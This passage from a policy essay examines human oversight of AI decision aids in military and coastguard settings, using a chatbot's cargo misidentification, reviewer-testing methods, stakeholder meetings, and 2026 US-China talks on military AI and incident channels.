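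The commanders in the ship case were in a similar position, since a chatbot had identified the cargo and they apparently had only its report. A rule based on Lin's argument would forbid anyone to order force on the basis of an AI's finding without seeing some evidence that didn't pass through the AI. Such a rule would probably have caught the error, and following it doesn't require understanding how the model works.

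Lin lists six conditions that make a nuclear application of AI less risky: low stakes, similar commercial uses, time for people to review the output, a clear way to tell whether it is right, the ability to carry on if the AI fails, and a way to limit the damage. He thinks an application is more sensible the more of these conditions it meets.

The list gives a misleadingly favourable result when applied to the ship. The case meets five of the six conditions: companies use chatbots to read shipping documents, a cargo ship is slow enough to allow a review, an inspection can establish what is on board, analysts can write reports without AI, and commanders can call off a boarding. It fails only the condition on stakes, and the analyst may not have known how high they would become. Lin warns that the conditions don't share a common scale, so nobody should simply add them up. For strategic advice,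 high stakes should probably trigger a check however many other conditions the use meets.

### When the check becomes a formality

Most of these rules depend on a person noticing an error, which people often fail to do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies may then do harm, because a required human check makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt.

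The ship case supports him. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to an article NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Humans were in the loop at every stage of the ship operation, but Israel National News reports that a source told CNN there was no real guidance on how a human in the loop is supposed to prevent harm. This lack of guidance may matter more in future, because the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

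Green proposes requiring agencies to show that human review works before they rely on it. They can test it by planting known errors in the material reviewers see, then removing those errors before anything goes out. A reviewer who finds only 3 of 20 adds very little, so her approval is little reason to trust a report. One who finds all 20 probably catches at least 86% of similar errors (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and reviewers should also see sound reports, so that rejecting everything doesn't earn a perfect score.

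Checks can also delay tools that save lives. A memorandum on drone defences that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how to limit the delay. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, each approval step must have a responsible owner and a deadline, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The military services can't repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum doesn't cover decision aids, but the approach would suit them if a new version of an LLM counted as a material change until tests showed otherwise.

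A deadline also makes it harder to use a check as an excuse for delay. An official who must approve or reject a report within an hour, and give a reason, can't let it sit until the ship has reached port. But she can't review reports properly if 60 arrive in that hour, so whoever sets the deadline has to provide enough reviewers.

The department told NOTUS in a statement that responsibility for lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command. This makes it clearer who is to blame than who must check what. The software instruction is better because it makes developers accountable and lists what reviewers must look for. An equivalent for the ship report would have made the analyst responsible for opening the manifest, a specialist for confirming the cargo, the commander for asking whether both had happened, and a senior official for giving them the time they needed.

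## Dialogue among users, developers, affected people and rival states

A rule can require a specialist to confirm what a ship is carrying, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot gets cargo wrong. The people who could work that out are usually in different offices, and some are in different countries. Developers have test results, and users know the conditions they work in. The people affected know which errors do the most damage, and a rival government knows how it would interpret a move made on an AI system's advice. They could learn a lot by talking to each other, although each has reasons to keep quiet.

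The coastguard's cargo tool shows why dialogue is useful. In unfamiliar waters it wrongly flags 15% of lawful cargoes, so only 1.3% of those it flags there are illicit, too few to justify even a radio call. Suppose the developer knows that every test ship came from the home region, but not that officers now use the tool elsewhere. The officers know nothing about the tests, and shippers know that the coastguard keeps querying their fertiliser but not that a tool is behind it.

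If fertiliser accounts for four-fifths of the false flags, the officers can ignore flags on fertiliser and check it through the exporters' papers instead. They then have to query 2,994 lawful cargoes in every 100,000 because of a flag, down from 14,970. As long as no smuggler is declaring his cargo as fertiliser, the chance that a remaining flag is right rises back to 6%, and the radio call is worth making again. This remedy requires no change to the tool, but none of the three groups could have found it alone.

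If the coastguard announces an exemption for fertiliser ships, smugglers will disguise their cargo as fertiliser. The coastguard should therefore let shippers report a problem without telling them how it was fixed, and should keep inspecting some fertiliser ships at random.

### What people other than the user look for

Most research on trust in AI focuses on direct users. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead interviewed seven people who build or manage AI systems and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions, mostly job applicants. Both groups cared more about who had built a system and who was using it than about its features. Eight of the 14 thought certification affects trust, but the five affected people among those eight said it matters who issues the certificate.

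It is reasonable for someone who can't judge a system to judge the people behind it instead, but this works badly when their reputation comes from something other than the system. One interviewee said that people trusted Tesla's products because they liked Elon Musk. A practitioner expected new users to trust an AI system on hearing that 90% of its existing users found its feedback interesting, though that figure measures popularity rather than accuracy. Another thought that trust was intact as long as there weren't too many complaints. In strategic work, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system can be trusted, because the crew of a ship boarded by mistake can't complain to the developer of a chatbot they have never heard of, and nobody complains about a missed warning until the attack comes.

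Practitioners and affected people disagreed about what developers should disclose. Practitioners stressed openness about their own work, such as how they prepare data, but none of the affected people mentioned this in connection with trust. Some practitioners also believed in explaining individual recommendations. One affected person replied, in effect, that anyone with time to study the explanations would have made the decision themselves. The affected people wanted practical knowledge about the particular system that had judged them, and a chance to object.

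One of them distrusted any mixture of human and machine, because nobody had defined the human's role and it wasn't clear whose view took priority. This is a fair complaint about decision adjuncts in general. The organisation can answer it by telling people beforehand who decides and what the system contributes.

Interviews with fourteen people, some recruited through colleagues and friends, can't show how common these views are. The affected people hadn't dealt with the systems these practitioners built, and their cases concerned jobs, loans and access to services. The interviews are also about attitudes, so they suggest what each group would want from a conversation but don't show that having one would make anyone's reliance on AI better calibrated.

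### A meeting about the cargo tool

One workable format is a meeting every three months, with an extra one whenever the developer changes the model. This suggestion is based on argument rather than trials. The coastguard might apply it as follows.

| Who attends | What they disclose | What can change as a result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's test engineer | Error rates by region and type of cargo, including where nobody has tested | Where officers may act on a flag |
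| Two boarding officers, one of whom often overrides the tool | Their overrides, and what inspections found | What a flag permits, from a radio call to a boarding |
| A shippers' representative | Which lawful cargoes the coastguard keeps querying, and what a delay costs | The action threshold for each step |
| Police from the port where illicit cargo lands | Shipments that the tool missed | How many unflagged ships officers check |
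| A diplomat who knows the neighbouring country | How its government would read a boarding | Who must approve boarding its ships |
| The head of operations, who chairs | The decision and the reasons for it, in writing | Whether the tool stays in use |

Before anyone speaks, each participant writes down how often they think the tool flags lawful ships in each region. If the developer writes 3% for the new region, the officers 10% and the shippers 30%, the group knows what to look into first. Officers can then inspect a random sample of ships there. If they find 100 lawful ships and the tool has flagged 15 of them, the true rate is probably between 9% and 23%. Only the officers' estimate falls within that range.

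The police attend the meeting because shippers alone would push the coastguard to rely on the tool too little. Shippers suffer when the tool wrongly flags a cargo, but hardly at all when it misses one it should have flagged. The shippers' representative should also leave before the engineer lists the tool's weaknesses, since a list of cargoes it hasn't been tested on would be very useful to a smuggler.

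The chair has to end the meeting by deciding whether to keep, narrow, widen or suspend the tool's approved uses. If the choice isn't real, the other participants will notice and send deputies to the next meeting instead of coming themselves.

For a decision like the blockade, many of the people affected live in the blockaded country and can't join the dialogue. A specialist can try to speak for them, which is better than nothing. Asking an LLM to play their part is a weaker substitute, given how much the models' nuclear advice changed when the country's name changed.

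### Declarations and summits

Governments have more to hide from each other than coastguards and shippers do, but each still benefits when the others judge accurately how far to trust their AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which people first overestimate a new technology and later, after it has improved, underestimate it. If a rival's officers overestimate a system that detects missile launches, a false alarm from it endangers other countries too.

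The article recommends confidence-building measures, which are tools from the Cold War for rivals who both want to avoid an unintended war. They include dialogue, shared norms and agreements on how forces behave when they meet.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the broadest existing measure of this kind that bears on AI advice. It covers software that supports decisions as well as weapons, but it isn't legally binding. States that endorse it say they will train personnel to understand the limits of AI systems and to reduce automation bias, test systems within well-defined uses, and have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. They also promise to release appropriate information about what they have done, though each government decides what is appropriate. According to the same article,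 sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The United States and China, the two countries whose practices matter most, stopped endorsing the summit texts as these became more specific. Both backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

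China is still willing to discuss the governance of military AI. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, describes a joint statement by the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. The statement commits China to very little, but further talks remain possible.

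The best-known agreement between the two rivals is a single sentence from a November 2024 meeting in Lima, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It mattered because China had not said this jointly with the United States before. But the sentence covers only the final decision, so it allows for Lin's case of a president whose only information comes from software. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further on paper, promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" applies to advice, which the joint sentence does not cover.

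### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, a different set of officials from China and the United States held the two countries' first dialogue on AI as part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

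On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, gives 27 November as the confirmed date for the next round. It isn't clear from published reports whether the meeting took place.

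Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

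Centrum.cz also asks whether involvement would mean approving a whole operation or confirming each strike. The wording Bessent gave would have permitted the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

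The incident channel is just as undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't say who would staff it or what happens after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the November round might settle, including a shared definition of a major risk, which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. These are the right questions, but the examples are models that escape or run out of control. A chatbot that works normally and misreads a manifest would probably fall outside the channel, just as it falls outside most domestic rules on reporting incidents.

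### Whether talks justify any confidence

Sceptics have a strong case, because a satellite that can photograph a missile silo can't show whether a colonel opened the sources behind a report. Lin's view that nobody could verify limits on a rival's AI applies especially to decision aids, which are ordinary software on ordinary computers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

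When a rival state voluntarily reports an embarrassing incident, that can be stronger evidence of care than a promise of human control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 50% chance that a rival's staff properly check AI advice before acting on it. A careful rival would promise human control 95% of the time and a careless one 85% of the time, because the promise is easy to make. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so hearing the promise should raise the estimate only to 53%. If a careful rival would voluntarily report an embarrassing incident 40% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time, a report should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

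Governments have strong reasons not to send such reports. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to tell Beijing that a chatbot had nearly caused it to board a Chinese ship. Doing so would reveal a weakness, how American analysts work, and what kind of false cargo entry might fool them next time.

Still, some exchanges are useful even if the other side is lying. If American officials hand over a good set of test cases for early-warning software, Chinese engineers can run it on their own system and learn something about their false alarms, without having to believe anything the Americans say about the American system. The Americans benefit too, since they would be the target if China acted on a false alarm. Sharing tests reveals what a country worries about, and Bessent also wants American laboratories to keep their lead, but tests for avoiding false alarms give away less than most.

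Asking a question during a crisis can also be more useful than getting a promise in advance, because somebody can check the answer within hours or days. An inspection settled the Yinhe dispute of 1993 after China's denials had failed to.

A channel has to be open for that to work. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended contact in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and that the two countries made little use of the channel after agreeing in November 2023 to restore it. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026, though it was not specifically about AI. The AI dialogue is part of trade talks, which is a weakness while the two governments are fighting over chips. In it, a treasury secretary meets a vice-premier for the economy, and neither runs a headquarters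 where officers use AI advice.

Talks about AI may also fail to address why a government takes risks with it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear powers are less likely to adopt AI dangerously if they are confident they could retaliate after an attack. A government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a motive to let software speed up its response, whatever its diplomats have said about human control. If that is right, reassuring governments that their missiles would survive a first strike would reduce the danger more than further statements about AI.

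On balance the talks seem worth having, because they require little effort and could prevent a misunderstanding, but they don't yet justify much confidence. The danger is that a leader will rely too heavily on a rival's promise, just as one can rely too heavily on a machine. For example, a leader might send ships closer to the rival's coast on the assumption that a careful person will be reading the rival's warning screen.

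### What outsiders could observe

Some results of these talks would be visible without access to anyone's secret systems.

| Outcome | What would show that it is real | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Named offices, and test calls that somebody answers | Agreed in September, with no public details of staffing |
| Agreed definitions | A published list of incidents and reporting deadlines | On Yuyuan Tantian's list of possible topics |
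| Shared incident reports | A report that the other side confirms receiving | No public example |
| Agreed test methods | Both sides publishing results from the same tests | Bessent expected an exchange of practices, with no published method |
| Human involvement in military decisions | A text stating what the human must check | Bessent's spoken account only |

The US and Chinese militaries already discuss their encounters at sea. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how each side had carried out the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft over the year, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, that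 would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning.

Reviewing AI advice together would be harder than reviewing incidents at sea, because both crews see a near-collision between destroyers and have recordings of it, while only one side knows when a chatbot misreads a manifest. However, bad advice that matters usually leads to something the other side can see, such as aircraft circling a cargo ship for no obvious reason. A review could start with China asking why the aircraft came, and the American officers would then have to decide how much to say about the chatbot.
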